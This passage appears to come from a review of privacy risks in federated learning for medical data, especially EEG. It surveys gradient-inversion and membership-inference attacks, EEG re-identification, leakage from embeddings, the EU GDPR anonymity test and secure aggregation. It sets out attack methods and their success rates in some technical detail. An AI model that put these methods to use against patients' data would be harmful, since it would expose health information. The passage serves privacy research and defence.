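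Researchers also disagree about when in training an update leaks most. Fan and colleagues recovered images better from randomly initialised models than from pre-trained ones, and saw little change after the first few rounds. Hatamizadeh and colleagues recovered more recognisable images from pre-trained models and from later rounds. Guo and colleagues' theory supports the first result, because a well-trained model produces similar gradients for different examples. A hospital can't safely assume that either the early or the late rounds are harmless.

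Computing power is not much of an obstacle to reconstruction, since FedLeak took about 20 minutes per attack on one consumer graphics card. Adding clients' updates together hindered reconstruction far more. When the server had access only to the sum of two clients' twelve-step updates, reconstruction became much worse, and with three clients it failed.

### The latest attack and the latest defence

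Hospitals increasingly start from a large pre-trained model and adjust only a small part of it, so each site sends far fewer numbers. One common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that attacks on models tuned with such methods could still recover low-resolution images but failed on high-resolution ones.

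In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied why such attacks work poorly. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and adds numbers to each patch to mark its position. LoRA freezes those numbers, so the gradient contains little information about where each patch belongs. Reconstructions often had plausible patches in the wrong places.

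Badiya and colleagues let the server specify a slightly different model from the start, with trainable position markers in every layer. On single CIFAR-10 images after one step, this raised the PSNR of an existing generator-based attack from 15.77 to 25.91. On 128-pixel-wide face photographs, it rose from 11.71 to 19.54. On CIFAR-10, the attack still reached 20.97 with batches of four, but the benefit shrank with batches of 16 and 32.

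When each client held 16 images and took two to eight steps, the improved attack scored only 13.1 to 13.6 decibels. It still beat the original attack by more than two decibels, but the reconstructed images were far less accurate than after a single step.

The researchers describe their server as honest-but-curious because it designs the model openly and then follows the protocol. One could dispute the label, since the design is meant to make the attack easier. They report that this design does not reduce the model's accuracy, so a hospital would have no obvious reason to object. Whoever chooses the architecture can therefore partly control what the updates reveal without doing anything a participant would recognise as tampering. The attack also needs a generator trained on images similar to the site's own.

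*A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called HyperFL++. Each site splits its network into a feature extractor and a classifier. A second network, the hypernetwork, produces the feature extractor's parameters from a short list of numbers private to the site. The site sends only the hypernetwork's parameters and keeps the private numbers and the classifier, so the server lacks part of the model it would need to compute the gradient of a candidate image.

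The researchers tested HyperFL++ on single images, using the 2020 attack by Geiping and colleagues. On handwritten characters, the attack scored 32.64 under ordinary federated averaging and 8.93 under HyperFL++. On CIFAR-10, it scored 16.16 and 8.31, respectively. HyperFL++ also kept its accuracy, reaching 71.8% on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, compared with 70.0% for federated averaging.

These are large reductions under conditions that favour the attacker, since a single image is the easiest target. But the attack was six years old, and the researchers did not report a test against FedLeak. They argue that the method is secure partly because a server would have to search for the missing parameters and the image together, which they consider practically impossible. The progress from SPEAR to SPEAR++ shows that such assurances can quickly become outdated.

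The table lists the main results. The scores come from different images and models, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

| Study | Images and model | Images behind one update | Local steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pre-trained ResNet-18 | 1 | 1 | Closer to the original than the starting image |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | The same | 8 to 512 | 1 to 128 | No closer than the starting image |
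| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | About 500 | 40 to 50 | A few vaguely recognisable, by eye |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, fully connected network | About 50 | 8 to 10 | Clear, by eye |
| Fan and colleagues | Tissue images, pre-trained ResNet-10 | 16 | 1 | PSNR 18.40 |
| Fan and colleagues | The same | About 200 | 12 | PSNR 13.55; 20.4% recognisable |
| Badiya and colleagues | CIFAR-10, vision transformer with LoRA | 1 | 1 | PSNR 25.91 |
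| Badiya and colleagues | The same | 16 | 2 to 8 | PSNR 13.1 to 13.6 |

No attack in the table recovered examples from an update built from thousands of them. The largest successful attacks were on updates built from about 200 images, and they recovered only some of those images. In 2022, however, the limit was between one image and eight. Because the limit has risen, a hospital with more data than the best published attack can handle may not stay protected.

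### Electricity use and batteries

Signals differ from images in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. In *TS-Inverse*, Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first systematic tests of reconstruction on models that forecast time series. In their example, a model takes a stretch of past readings from a household electricity meter and predicts the next stretch. An honest-but-curious server tries to recover both stretches from the gradient from a single batch.

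The server has to recover two signals here, because the "label" is itself a series of numbers. The sign rule that exposes the class of an image doesn't apply. In exchange, the size of the gradient becomes more useful. Take the single neuron from the earlier example, with input $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and suppose that it predicts 1.0 and that the loss is the squared difference between the prediction $z$ and the true value $y$. The error signal is then

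$$\delta = 2(z - y).$$

If $\delta$ is 0.3, the true value must be $1.0 - 0.15 = 0.85$. An attacker who kept only the direction of the gradient could still recover the input by division, but would not know $\delta$ and so could not work out the true value.

Meijer and colleagues saw this effect. Attacks that compared whole gradients recovered both signals well from simple networks. Attacks that compared only the gradients' directions, as Geiping and colleagues' does, gave noisier forecasts of what had come next, although comparing directions had improved results on photographs.

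The penalty on differences between neighbouring values also behaved differently. Applying it to either the past or the future stretch of consumption made the reconstruction of the past stretch worse, though applying it to the future stretch improved the reconstruction of that stretch. Electricity use jumps suddenly when somebody switches on an appliance, and a penalty that favours smooth curves tends to remove these jumps.

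The researchers then built an attack for this kind of data. It first trains a separate network on outside data similar to the target's to estimate each value's likely range from a gradient. It then searches near those ranges, favouring signals with a regular period and trend. Across four datasets and every type of network except recurrent ones, the attack reduced reconstruction error by a factor of two to ten compared with earlier attacks.

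A recurrent network processes a series one moment at a time and carries a running summary forward. The version tested here, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), has gates that control how much of the old summary it keeps. According to Meijer and colleagues, the GRU resists reconstruction because it forgets selectively, so many different series can lead to the same summary. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the gradient lacks the information. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also hindered the basic attacks, but one attack overcame it by treating the pattern of missing neurons as another unknown to search for.

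The conditions favoured the attacker. The server knew every training setting, had outside data resembling the target's, and saw a single gradient step. Each series had only one channel, with values between 0 and 1. The results may not hold for a hospital that takes hundreds of steps on twenty channels.

A second experiment used measurements from electric-car batteries, which can reveal mileage and habits of use. *Privacy Auditing of Lithium-Ion Battery Ageing Model by Recovering Time-Series Data* (2025) describes a transformer that predicts how a battery ages. The attacker has one client's update before the server combines it with others. The attack starts from a random signal and repeatedly alters it, keeping changes that bring its gradient closer to the observed one. When the client added noise to its update, the reconstruction error stopped falling at a level that depended on the amount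 of noise.

The battery study counts an attack as successful if it recovers at least one signal from a batch. That standard is strict enough for privacy, because exposing even one driver is a breach. But a successful attack may have recovered anywhere from one signal to the whole batch.

### What carries over to EEG

No published experiment seems to have measured how accurately a server can recover EEG from a federated update. In 2025, Meijer and colleagues knew of no earlier work on reconstructing any kind of time series from gradients, and the battery study from the same year calls the area largely unexplored. Any claim about whether updates could expose brain recordings therefore has to rely on experiments with images and these other signals.

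The same algebra applies to a window of EEG and a row of pixels, so larger batches and more local steps will make it harder to reconstruct a single window from an update, just as they do for images.

The numerical results from images are much harder to apply to EEG. In Baykara and colleagues' best-performing federation, each site trained on 10,000 windows of 256 values per round, or 2.56 million values. In Fan and colleagues' twelve-step test, a client trained on 192 tissue images containing almost 29 million values, and volunteers still recognised a fifth of the reconstructions. Each EEG update therefore covers fewer values than the imaging update, but far more examples and probably far more training steps. Nobody has shown which of these counts matters for reconstructing EEG, and the two networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

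The windows in Baykara and colleagues' data overlap heavily, which further complicates the count. Ten thousand windows may represent far fewer independent stretches of signal, so the number of windows doesn't measure how well any one patient is hidden.

The assumptions that improve reconstructions of photographs will often be wrong for EEG. Epileptic spikes are brief and steep, so a preference for smooth signals would suppress the feature a clinician looks for. The periodicity that helped with electricity meters comes from daily habits, and a two-second window is too short to show it. An attacker would need another source of knowledge about plausible recordings. Large public EEG collections exist, as Sun and colleagues note, so outside data are easier to find for scalp recordings than for implanted electrodes. It is an open question whether such data would help as much as a face generator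 helps in reconstructing faces.

Unlike in the single-channel experiments, a correct reconstruction of a multichannel recording has to assign each trace to the right electrode, because where a seizure starts is part of the clinical information. A reconstruction can get the content roughly right and its arrangement wrong, as happened with the misplaced patches in Badiya and colleagues' reconstructed images. On the other hand, nearby electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so the channels are not independent unknowns.

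Most EEG models in hospital federations classify windows, so the server can often recover the labels as it does with images. With only two categories, many examples in a batch will share a label. Guo and colleagues' theory predicts that this makes reconstruction harder, because examples of one class tend to have similar gradients. But Fan and colleagues' attack reconstructed tissue images slightly better from clients whose images all belonged to one class (a score of 18.82) than from clients with all five classes (17.73).

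It is unclear whether recurrent networks' resistance to reconstruction extends to EEG. Meijer and colleagues tested it on forecasts from one-channel series, so a hospital that chose a recurrent model for privacy would be relying on a result from quite different conditions. Where each client is one person, as in Jia and colleagues' study, every window in an update comes from that person, so an attacker needs no further step to link even a partly successful reconstruction to them.

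### Judging whether a recovered trace is right

A researcher who attacks an EEG model can compare the reconstruction with the original recording, but image scores such as PSNR are a poor measure of how well they match. Suppose a channel's values range from $-100$ to 100 microvolts but typically lie about 20 microvolts from zero. A reconstruction that is just a flat line at zero has a typical error of 20 microvolts, or 10% of the range. Its PSNR is therefore 20 decibels, enough for the highest risk category on Fan and colleagues' scale, although it contains no information about the patient.

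The percentage error that Meijer and colleagues used is also poorly suited to EEG. It divides each error by the size of the values involved, which works for electricity consumption because it is never negative. An EEG voltage crosses zero many times a second, and near each crossing a tiny error becomes a very large percentage.

Correlation avoids both problems, since a flat line correlates with nothing, but it is very sensitive to timing. If a reconstruction contains the patient's 10-hertz rhythm shifted by 50 milliseconds, half a cycle, its correlation with the original is $-1$, even though a clinician would see the same rhythm. Comparing the power at each frequency would give this reconstruction a perfect score, but it would give the same score to many signals with different waveforms, including ones without the spike that mattered. A convincing study would therefore have to report several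 measures and say which kind of disclosure each one concerns.

A test of reconstruction on signals would also need a baseline, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues' comparison with the starting image transfers well. An attacker who has never seen an update can already guess that a sleeping adult's EEG contains slow waves, so a reconstruction with slow waves reveals something only if it is closer to the patient's recording than that guess.

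Their second test also transfers to EEG. For each reconstruction, they searched all the clients' images for the nearest match and checked whether it came from the attacked client. The client with one X-ray scored a perfect 1.0. For EEG, the search pool would have to include other windows from the same patient and windows from other patients, to distinguish recovering a particular moment from recovering the patient's general pattern. The test would also have to treat heavily overlapping windows as one. Otherwise it would count a reconstruction as a failure for matching a neighbouring window that shares 1.9 of its two seconds with the correct one.

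All these tests require the original, which an attacker doesn't have. With photographs, the attacker can see whether the result shows a face. *No More Guessing* points out that this check largely fails for tables of numbers, where a wrong record looks as believable as a right one. With EEG, a trained reader could reject a trace that no brain would produce, but could not tell by looking whether a believable trace belonged to a particular patient.

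The attacker can measure the gradient distance. A large distance is a reliable sign that the attack failed, but a small one is weaker evidence that it succeeded, because of twin data and because nobody knows in advance how small the distance must be. The attacker can also repeat the attack from different starting points and trust the values on which the results agree. *No More Guessing* describes an earlier attack on tabular data that did this ten to thirty times, using considerable computation and without any guarantee.

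This uncertainty limits the harm, since an attacker who recovers one window in ten without knowing which one has gained much less than the recovery rate implies. But an attacker using SPEAR can tell correct reconstructions from false ones, though only when each example has more values than the batch has examples. Images usually meet that condition, and two-second windows of 256 values would too in batches of ordinary size, while tabular records rarely do. However, the check works on a single gradient from a fully connected ReLU layer, not on the sum of hundreds of local steps.

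## Learning who took part, who they are and what they have, without recovering a signal

An attacker can learn something damaging about a patient without recovering any EEG. Suppose an epilepsy clinic trains a seizure predictor only on its own patients, then publishes the model, and an employer obtains a normal-looking EEG of a job applicant. If the employer can show that the clinic trained the model on the applicant's data, it learns that the applicant has epilepsy, although neither the model nor the EEG contains a diagnosis.

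How much membership reveals depends on who else took part. If half the participants were healthy volunteers, the employer would learn only that the applicant had about a 50% chance of having epilepsy. If the federation consisted of several epilepsy clinics, the employer would learn the diagnosis, because every participant has epilepsy, but not which clinic had treated the applicant.

### Membership inference on brain scans

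Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, attacked models that estimate age from anatomical MRI scans of the brain. The scans came from 10,446 healthy people in UK Biobank, a large British research collection. The researchers split 8,356 of the scans among eight simulated sites for training. Each site then attacked the other seven, giving 56 attacker-target pairs.

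The attack relies on overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training examples than on new ones. In the federation whose sites were most alike, one model's age estimates were off by an average of 2.16 years for training scans and 3.01 years for new ones. A scan with an unusually small error is therefore more likely to be a training scan. Gradients give a similar clue, because training pushes them towards zero on the data it uses. The attacker can calculate the gradient for any scan it holds from the shared model, without seeing another site's update.

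Each attacking site had the shared models from the last five rounds. It knew which scans it had trained on, and Gupta and colleagues also gave it some that no site had used. The site trained a classifier to tell these two groups apart using the model's age estimate, the person's true age and the gradients. It then applied the classifier to another site's training scans, mixed with an equal number of unused ones, so that guessing would be right half the time.

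The table gives the number of pairs in which the attack succeeded, meaning it was more than 50% accurate, and the average accuracy of the successful attacks. The 3D network processes the whole scan at once, and the 2D network processes it slice by slice.

| How the scans were divided among the sites | 3D network | 2D network |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, similar ages | 60.1% (56 of 56 pairs) | 58.1% (56 of 56) |
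| Equal numbers, different ages | 61.0% (28 of 56) | 60.3% (29 of 56) |
| Unequal numbers, different ages | 64.1% (25 of 56) | 63.8% (24 of 56) |

The rising percentages are misleading because the averages leave out failed attacks. In the first row, every attack on the 3D network was between 59% and 61% accurate. In the last row, the best attack on that network reached 83% and the worst 27%. The average accuracy over all 56 pairs in that federation was about 49%, no better than guessing.

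A classifier that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so one that scores 27% has learned a pattern that leads to wrong answers. Age is the likely cause. If a site's own patients are all old and its unused scans come from people of all ages, its classifier may partly learn to recognise old people instead of members. That would help in an attack on another site with old patients and hurt in an attack on a site with young ones. Gupta and colleagues did find that attacks worked better between sites with similar ages. When they gave the attackers only gradient sizes, without anyone's age, the 64.1% fell to 59.0% and the number of successful pairs rose from 25 to 29.

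The 60% from sites with similar patients is therefore the most trustworthy figure here, and age may account for much of the scores above 80%.

Suppose ten people in a group of 1,000 took part in training, and an attack is right about 60% of the participants and 60% of the others. It would flag six participants and 396 other people, so a flagged person would have a 1.5% chance of having taken part, up from 1% beforehand. That is weak evidence about a typical participant, but an average accuracy doesn't show whether the attack identifies a few people with much more certainty.

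The models Gupta and colleagues trained centrally on pooled scans were easier to attack. They also overfitted more. The 3D network's age estimates were off by 1.39 years on training scans and 3.13 years on new ones. The best attack was 78% accurate on the 3D network and 83% on the 2D one. An attack that used only the model's estimates and people's true ages still reached 76% and 82%, so keeping the parameters secret and only answering queries would have made little difference.

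An attack in the epilepsy case would have to do more than these experiments tested. The attackers had the exact scan that a site had trained on, whereas the employer has a different recording of the applicant. The participants were healthy, so membership revealed no diagnosis. Because the attackers used the shared model, a successful attack showed that some site in the federation had trained on the scan, but not which one. The server could in principle run the same test on each site's parameters before averaging them, but Gupta and colleagues did not try this.

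### Noise and pruning

Since the attack depends on overfitting, training methods that reduce overfitting should weaken it. Gupta and colleagues tried one such method on their centrally trained models. They limited how much each scan could affect the gradient and added random noise, which is the usual way to obtain a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Both the attacks and the models' age estimates became much less accurate. Across the amounts of noise tested, the models with the smallest gap between training and test error were the hardest to attack. The experiment doesn't show how much the same protection would reduce the accuracy of age estimates in a federation.

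In a follow-up, *Towards Sparsified Federated Neuroimaging Models via Weight Pruning*, Stripelis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether a smaller model would retain less information about its training data. They again used eight simulated sites and brain-age models. After each round, the server pruned the model by permanently removing some of the parameters closest to zero. The full 3D network had about 2.95 million parameters.

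In a federation whose sites had unequal numbers of scans but participants of similar ages, attacks on the full network averaged 66% and succeeded in 50 of the 56 pairs. The similarity in ages makes age a less likely explanation for that score than it was in the earlier study. After 95% of the parameters were removed, the attacks still averaged 65.9% and the age estimates were as good as before. Removing 99% reduced the attack average to 59.6% and raised the error in the age estimates from 2.88 to 3.02 years. The attack still succeeded in 47 pairs, even though the network had fewer than 30,000 parameters left.

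Pruning at the levels a hospital might choose to save bandwidth thus gave no protection here. Defences based on distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, have done better outside brain imaging. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, reports that they typically cut attack accuracy to between 50% and 55% with little loss of performance, in tests on general benchmarks such as small photographs and shopping records.

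### One person, thousands of windows

In the brain-age studies each person contributed one scan, so it made no difference whether the attacker asked about a scan or a person. It makes a large difference with EEG, because one person can contribute many windows. The 22 patients in the CHB-MIT part of Baykara and colleagues' federation supplied 2.76 million windows, or about 125,000 each.

A membership test that counts windows instead of patients can be badly misleading. Suppose a researcher trains on half of a patient's windows and treats the other half as "non-members". If the windows overlap heavily, those in the second half are mostly near-copies of those in the first. An attack that can't tell the two halves apart would appear to have failed, even though it may well be able to tell that the patient took part.

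An attacker can also combine many weak clues about the same person. Suppose an attack gives every window a score, and members' windows score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than non-members'. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random window from a member beats a random window from a non-member only 56% of the time. Now let the attacker average $n$ windows per person, where any two windows from the same person have correlation $\rho$. Measured in standard deviations of that average, the gap becomes

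$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}}.$$

A membership test that scores a member's window above a non-member's 56% of the time can pose almost no risk to a patient or a serious one, depending on how much new information each extra window brings. If the test averages 100 independent windows per patient, the gap between members and non-members is 2 standard deviations, and a member scores higher than a non-member 92% of the time. If the correlation between windows is 0.5, the gap is only 0.28 standard deviations, and a member scores higher 58% of the time.

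Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, count a person as a member if they contributed any data to training. They attacked encoders trained on electrocardiograms (ECG), which record the heart's electrical activity. An encoder is a network that turns each window of a recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other models to use. The researchers trained each encoder on a single dataset, without federated learning.

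The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows that overlapped by half and used up to 2,000 per person. In the simplest attack, the attacker received one score per window and averaged the 50 highest, because a few distinctive windows may contain most of the evidence. They then set the threshold so that the attack should wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, and measured the share of members it caught. They also report the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

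Small cohorts leaked the most about who took part. For one type of encoder, the simplest attack reached an AUC of 0.91 on BUTQDB, a small collection of wearable recordings, and identified 80% of members. On SHAREE, a larger collection from people with high blood pressure, the AUC was 0.64 and the attack identified 14%. Attackers who could see the embeddings identified every member of BUTQDB and 26% of the members of SHAREE.

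An attack that catches 26% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members would flag about three participants and ten others in the imaginary group of 1,000 people with ten participants. A flagged person would have roughly a one-in-five chance of having taken part, compared with 1.5% for the attack that was 60% accurate. Yet the attack that caught 26% of members had an AUC of only 0.69 on SHAREE, so a minority of participants can be fairly exposed even when the overall score looks mild.

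These figures probably overstate how well the attacks recognise individuals. The non-members came from other datasets, recorded with other equipment, so an attack could score perfectly by recognising the dataset rather than the person. BUTQDB's original recordings have 1,000 measurements a second and SHAREE's have 128, and traces of this difference may survive conversion to a common rate. Several of the detection rates are also exactly one third or two thirds, as one would expect from a handful of test subjects, which is too few to measure a 1% error rate reliably.

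Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the datasets but argue that recognising the contributing institution is also a privacy risk. Their argument is reasonable for the epilepsy clinic, because if an attacker can tell that a recording came from the clinic's equipment, the patient's diagnosis is exposed whether or not the model has memorised that patient's data. But recognising the equipment wouldn't help the employer, whose EEG of the applicant was recorded elsewhere.

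Similar attacks exist for federated models. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists one called subject inference, which targets people instead of single records. It was tested on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing rather than clinical data. Cohort size deserves attention in EEG federations because even large collections include few people. Baykara and colleagues' Siena and NCH sites had 14 patients each.

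### Recognising people by their EEG

In identity linkage, the attacker compares unnamed data with reference recordings of known people. A match with one of them links that person's name to everything else that came with the data.

EEG recordings can often be used to identify people under laboratory conditions. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) reports that in 2001, Paranjape and colleagues recognised people in a group of 40 with 49% to 85% accuracy from recordings made with their eyes open. It also reports that in 2010, Brigham and Kumar reached 99% accuracy among 102 people who were imagining speech, where guessing would be right 1% of the time.

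Connectivity, or how activity in different parts of the brain is related, also distinguishes people. One measure of it is phase synchronisation, the degree to which the rhythms at two electrodes keep in step. According to the same survey, a 2019 method using phase synchronisation was 97% accurate both among 20 people watching a video and among 12 people driving.

Such experiments often favour the attacker. *EEG fingerprinting* (2020) looked for a personal signature in a public collection of recordings from 109 people. After discarding noisy recordings, the study used those from 100 people with closed eyes and 95 with open eyes. The researchers cut each one-minute recording into five 12-second segments. When the reference and the target come from the same minute, the electrodes haven't moved and the person is in the same state, so the match may partly reflect the session rather than the brain.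 The 2025 survey concludes that recognising people reliably over long periods remains hard.

The attack can also name only people whose recordings are in the attacker's reference set. If a recording belongs to somebody else, a method that picks the closest of 102 known people will still name one of them, unless it has a rule for rejecting poor matches. However, hospitals have reference recordings of their own patients, and so does any company that keeps its customers' EEG.

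Removing names from the data doesn't remove the signature because, as Sun and colleagues point out, many features of a neural recording come from the person's own brain structure and patterns of response. The 2020 study looked for the signature in the power spectrum, the amount of activity at each frequency, which stays the same when a rhythm is shifted in time. An attacker in federated learning might therefore identify a patient from a reconstruction too poor for a neurologist to read. These experiments didn't test that, because they all began with real recordings rather than reconstructions.

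### What EEG embeddings give away

Embeddings are a middle case between a recording and a trained model. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) examined what an outsider can learn from the embeddings of three EEG foundation models, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. Foundation models are large encoders trained once on a lot of data so that others can reuse them. In this scenario, a company releases embeddings of people's EEG windows but not the recordings. The attacker computes embeddings for other recordings and trains a decoder to recover the power spectrum from an embedding.

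A decoder might do well simply by guessing the spectrum of an average EEG. To rule this out, Tai repeated each test with control embeddings that contained no information about the window, either random numbers or embeddings shuffled between windows, and subtracted the better control's score:

$$\text{gain} = \operatorname{corr}\big(A,\, g(E)\big) - \max_{C}\, \operatorname{corr}\big(A,\, g(C)\big).$$

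Here $A$ is the true spectrum, $E$ the embedding, $g$ the decoder and $C$ a control. A gain of zero means the attacker learned nothing from the embedding.

The table shows the gains for people whose data the decoder had never seen, and how often an attacker with reference embeddings picked the right person. EEGMMI is a public collection of recordings made while people moved or imagined moving, and Sleep-EDF contains sleep recordings.

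| Encoder and recordings | People | Gain for new people | Right person picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, EEGMMI | 20 | 0.40 | 95% |
| LaBraM, EEGMMI | 20 | 0.28 | 76% |
| EEGPT, EEGMMI | 20 | 0.39 | 47% |
| LaBraM, Sleep-EDF | 13 | 0.45 | 20% |

The spectrum could still be partly read in every case. On CHB-MIT, the children's epilepsy collection, LaBraM's embeddings gave a gain of 0.42. The samples were small, with about a third of the people held back for testing in each split, but every 95% confidence interval for new people was above zero.

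Because a correlation gain is hard to interpret, Tai also tested whether the Sleep-EDF embeddings reveal a person's sleep stage. A simple classifier identified which of five stages a new person was in with 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common stage. When each stage counted equally, the classifier's accuracy was 51%, compared with 20% for always guessing the same stage. Neither a power spectrum nor a sleep stage is a diagnosis, and Tai explicitly does not claim that embeddings reveal disease. Researchers inferred the traits in Xia and colleagues' review from recordings, and those traits may or may not survive in an embedding.

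Identification was much less consistent. BIOT's figure was 95%, but the reference and target windows came from the same recording run. When Tai left a gap in time between them, a related test on BIOT gave 82%. Sleep-EDF's 20% is not far above the 8% that guessing would give among 13 people. Matching requires reference embeddings of the right person, so the results for new people concern their spectra, not their identities.

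Membership tests on the same material revealed little, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.70 across eight settings. However, these were tests of whether a person's data had helped train a small classifier that used the embeddings. They don't show whether an attacker could tell that the data had helped train the foundation model.

A company that ran only the membership test might have concluded that its embeddings were safe to release. Heavy random noise reduced the attacker's rate of picking the right person from BIOT's embeddings from about 92% to 26%, but the embeddings still revealed spectral information, with a gain of 0.35 on windows from people in the decoder's training data. Encoders keep this information because later tasks need it, so it is difficult to remove without making the embedding less useful.

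Tai recovered no waveform, but also made no full attempt to. The check on raw signals only looked for neighbouring windows that were almost identical, so the study doesn't prove that recovering a waveform from these embeddings is impossible.

All of this concerns embeddings, not federated updates. An embedding describes one window, whereas a hospital's update mixes thousands of windows over many training steps. An attacker can also produce unlimited training examples for embeddings by running the encoder. An update is comparable to an embedding only when its gradient comes from a single example. The server can then often calculate the input to the last layer, as Geiping and colleagues proved, and that input is a kind of embedding. Tai's results suggest that such features could reveal an EEG's spectrum even if the server couldn't recover the waveform. They don't show how much of this information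 survives in an ordinary update.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

Whether a model can reveal any of this has legal consequences in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A hospital can therefore pass on an anonymous trained model without applying the regulation to it, but everyone who uses a model that isn't anonymous may be processing patients' personal data.

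The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the regulation applied consistently across Europe, addressed the question at the Irish authority's request in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). In the Board's view, a model is not anonymous merely because it consists of parameters, since information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in them in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original. National authorities must therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

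A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data from it directly, even as a statistical inference, or obtain that data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data. The authority has to consider all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account extra information an attacker may have, the cost and time of getting it, and technology that is still developing.

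Because the standard protects every person, a low average accuracy for an attack isn't enough to meet it. But Gupta and colleagues' attackers needed the person's own scan, and the Board's test depends partly on how likely anyone is to have one. Another hospital that treated the same patient might have one, though a stranger who downloads the model usually would not. The Board accepts that a model available only to an organisation's own staff may need less testing than one open to the public.

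The Board says membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios, and lists it with attribute inference and reconstruction among the attacks that a developer could test for. It warns that passing such a test is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Authorities should also look at how the developer trained the model, including steps against overfitting and techniques such as differential privacy. They may ask for the ratio of training data to parameters as well, but none of these checks is conclusive on its own.

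The Opinion's definition of a model includes models that will be trained further, so it could cover the intermediate models that a federation shares in every round as well as the final one. The Opinion does not analyse the stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health data. If a hospital in an epilepsy federation claims that its model is anonymous, it has to be able to show this. If its documents don't convince the authority, the authority can find that the hospital has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance, without having to extract any patient's data itself.

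## How secure aggregation hides each hospital's update

The reconstruction attacks by an honest-but-curious server all start from one hospital's update, which the server receives separately from the others. The averaging formula uses only the weighted sum of the updates, so training would work just as well if the server learned that sum and never saw the individual updates. Fan and colleagues' attack on tissue images failed once the server had access only to the sum of three clients' updates.

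Secure aggregation gives the server the sum alone. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, designed the protocol that many later ones follow. If site $k$ holds the update $x_k$, the server should learn

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k$$

and nothing more about any single update than this sum implies. Cryptographers make "nothing more" precise by asking whether somebody who knew only the sum could have made up all the messages that the server received. If no feasible computation could tell the made-up messages from the real ones, the real ones can't have told the server anything beyond the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that their protocol meets this standard, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve. The definition sets no limit on what the sum itself may reveal.

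Federated averaging needs a weighted sum, so each hospital can multiply its update by its number of windows $n_k$ and send $n_k$ as an extra entry in the list. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the $n_k$. It learns the federation's total number of windows but not each hospital's count, which is one of the facts that Baykara and colleagues tried to keep private.

### Masks that cancel

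Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 3 and 4, and the server should learn only that they add up to 12. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 7 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its own number and the other subtracts it:

- A sends $5 + 7 + 2 = 14$.
- B sends $3 - 7 + 6 = 2$.
- C sends $4 - 2 - 6 = -4$.

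The server adds 14, 2 and $-4$ to get 12. The masks cancel in this sum because each one occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The server can't work out from the three messages what each hospital held, because the messages would have been the same if A had held 1, B 1 and C 10, with masks of 7, 6 and 8.

With ordinary addition, the server could still learn something about a hospital's number. If the hospitals drew their masks from 0 to 9 and A sent 23, the server could work out that A's number was at least 5, since two masks can add up to at most 18. The protocol therefore uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 100, C sends 96 instead of $-4$, and the server adds 14, 2 and 96 to get 112, which wraps around to 12. If each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so is each message, whatever the hospital's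 own number. Bonawitz and colleagues state the general result that the masked values look completely random except that they have the right sum.

The modulus must be larger than any sum that could occur, or the total would wrap round and be wrong. Modular arithmetic also needs whole numbers, while updates consist of small positive and negative fractions. Each hospital therefore limits the size of its update and rounds every entry to one of a fixed set of levels. These steps can affect the trained model slightly, but the masks have no effect on it because they cancel exactly.

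If B gives the server its two masks, 7 and 6, the server can remove them from A's and C's messages, but the mask of 2 that A and C share still hides both their values. The server learns only that those values add up to 9, which B and the server could have found anyway by subtracting B's 3 from 12. If both B and C help the server, A has no protection left, because masking hides a hospital's value only among those of other hospitals that keep their masks secret.

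### Agreeing on a mask through the server

A real update is a long list of numbers, and each needs its own mask. For a network with about 60,000 parameters and four bytes per number, every pair of hospitals would have to exchange 240,000 bytes of masks in every round. Bonawitz and colleagues instead have each pair agree on one short secret number, the seed, which both hospitals expand into the full list of masks with a pseudorandom generator. The generator always produces the same list from the same seed, and the list looks random to anyone who doesn't know the seed.

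The hospitals can agree on the seed even though all their messages pass through the server. They use Diffie-Hellman key agreement, which works as follows with very small numbers. Everyone knows the base 5 and the modulus 23. A picks the private key 9, computes $5^9$ and publishes the remainder after division by 23, which is 11. C picks 15 and in the same way publishes 19. Then A raises C's public key to its own private key and C does the reverse:

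$$19^9 \equiv 11^{15} \equiv 10 \pmod{23}.$$

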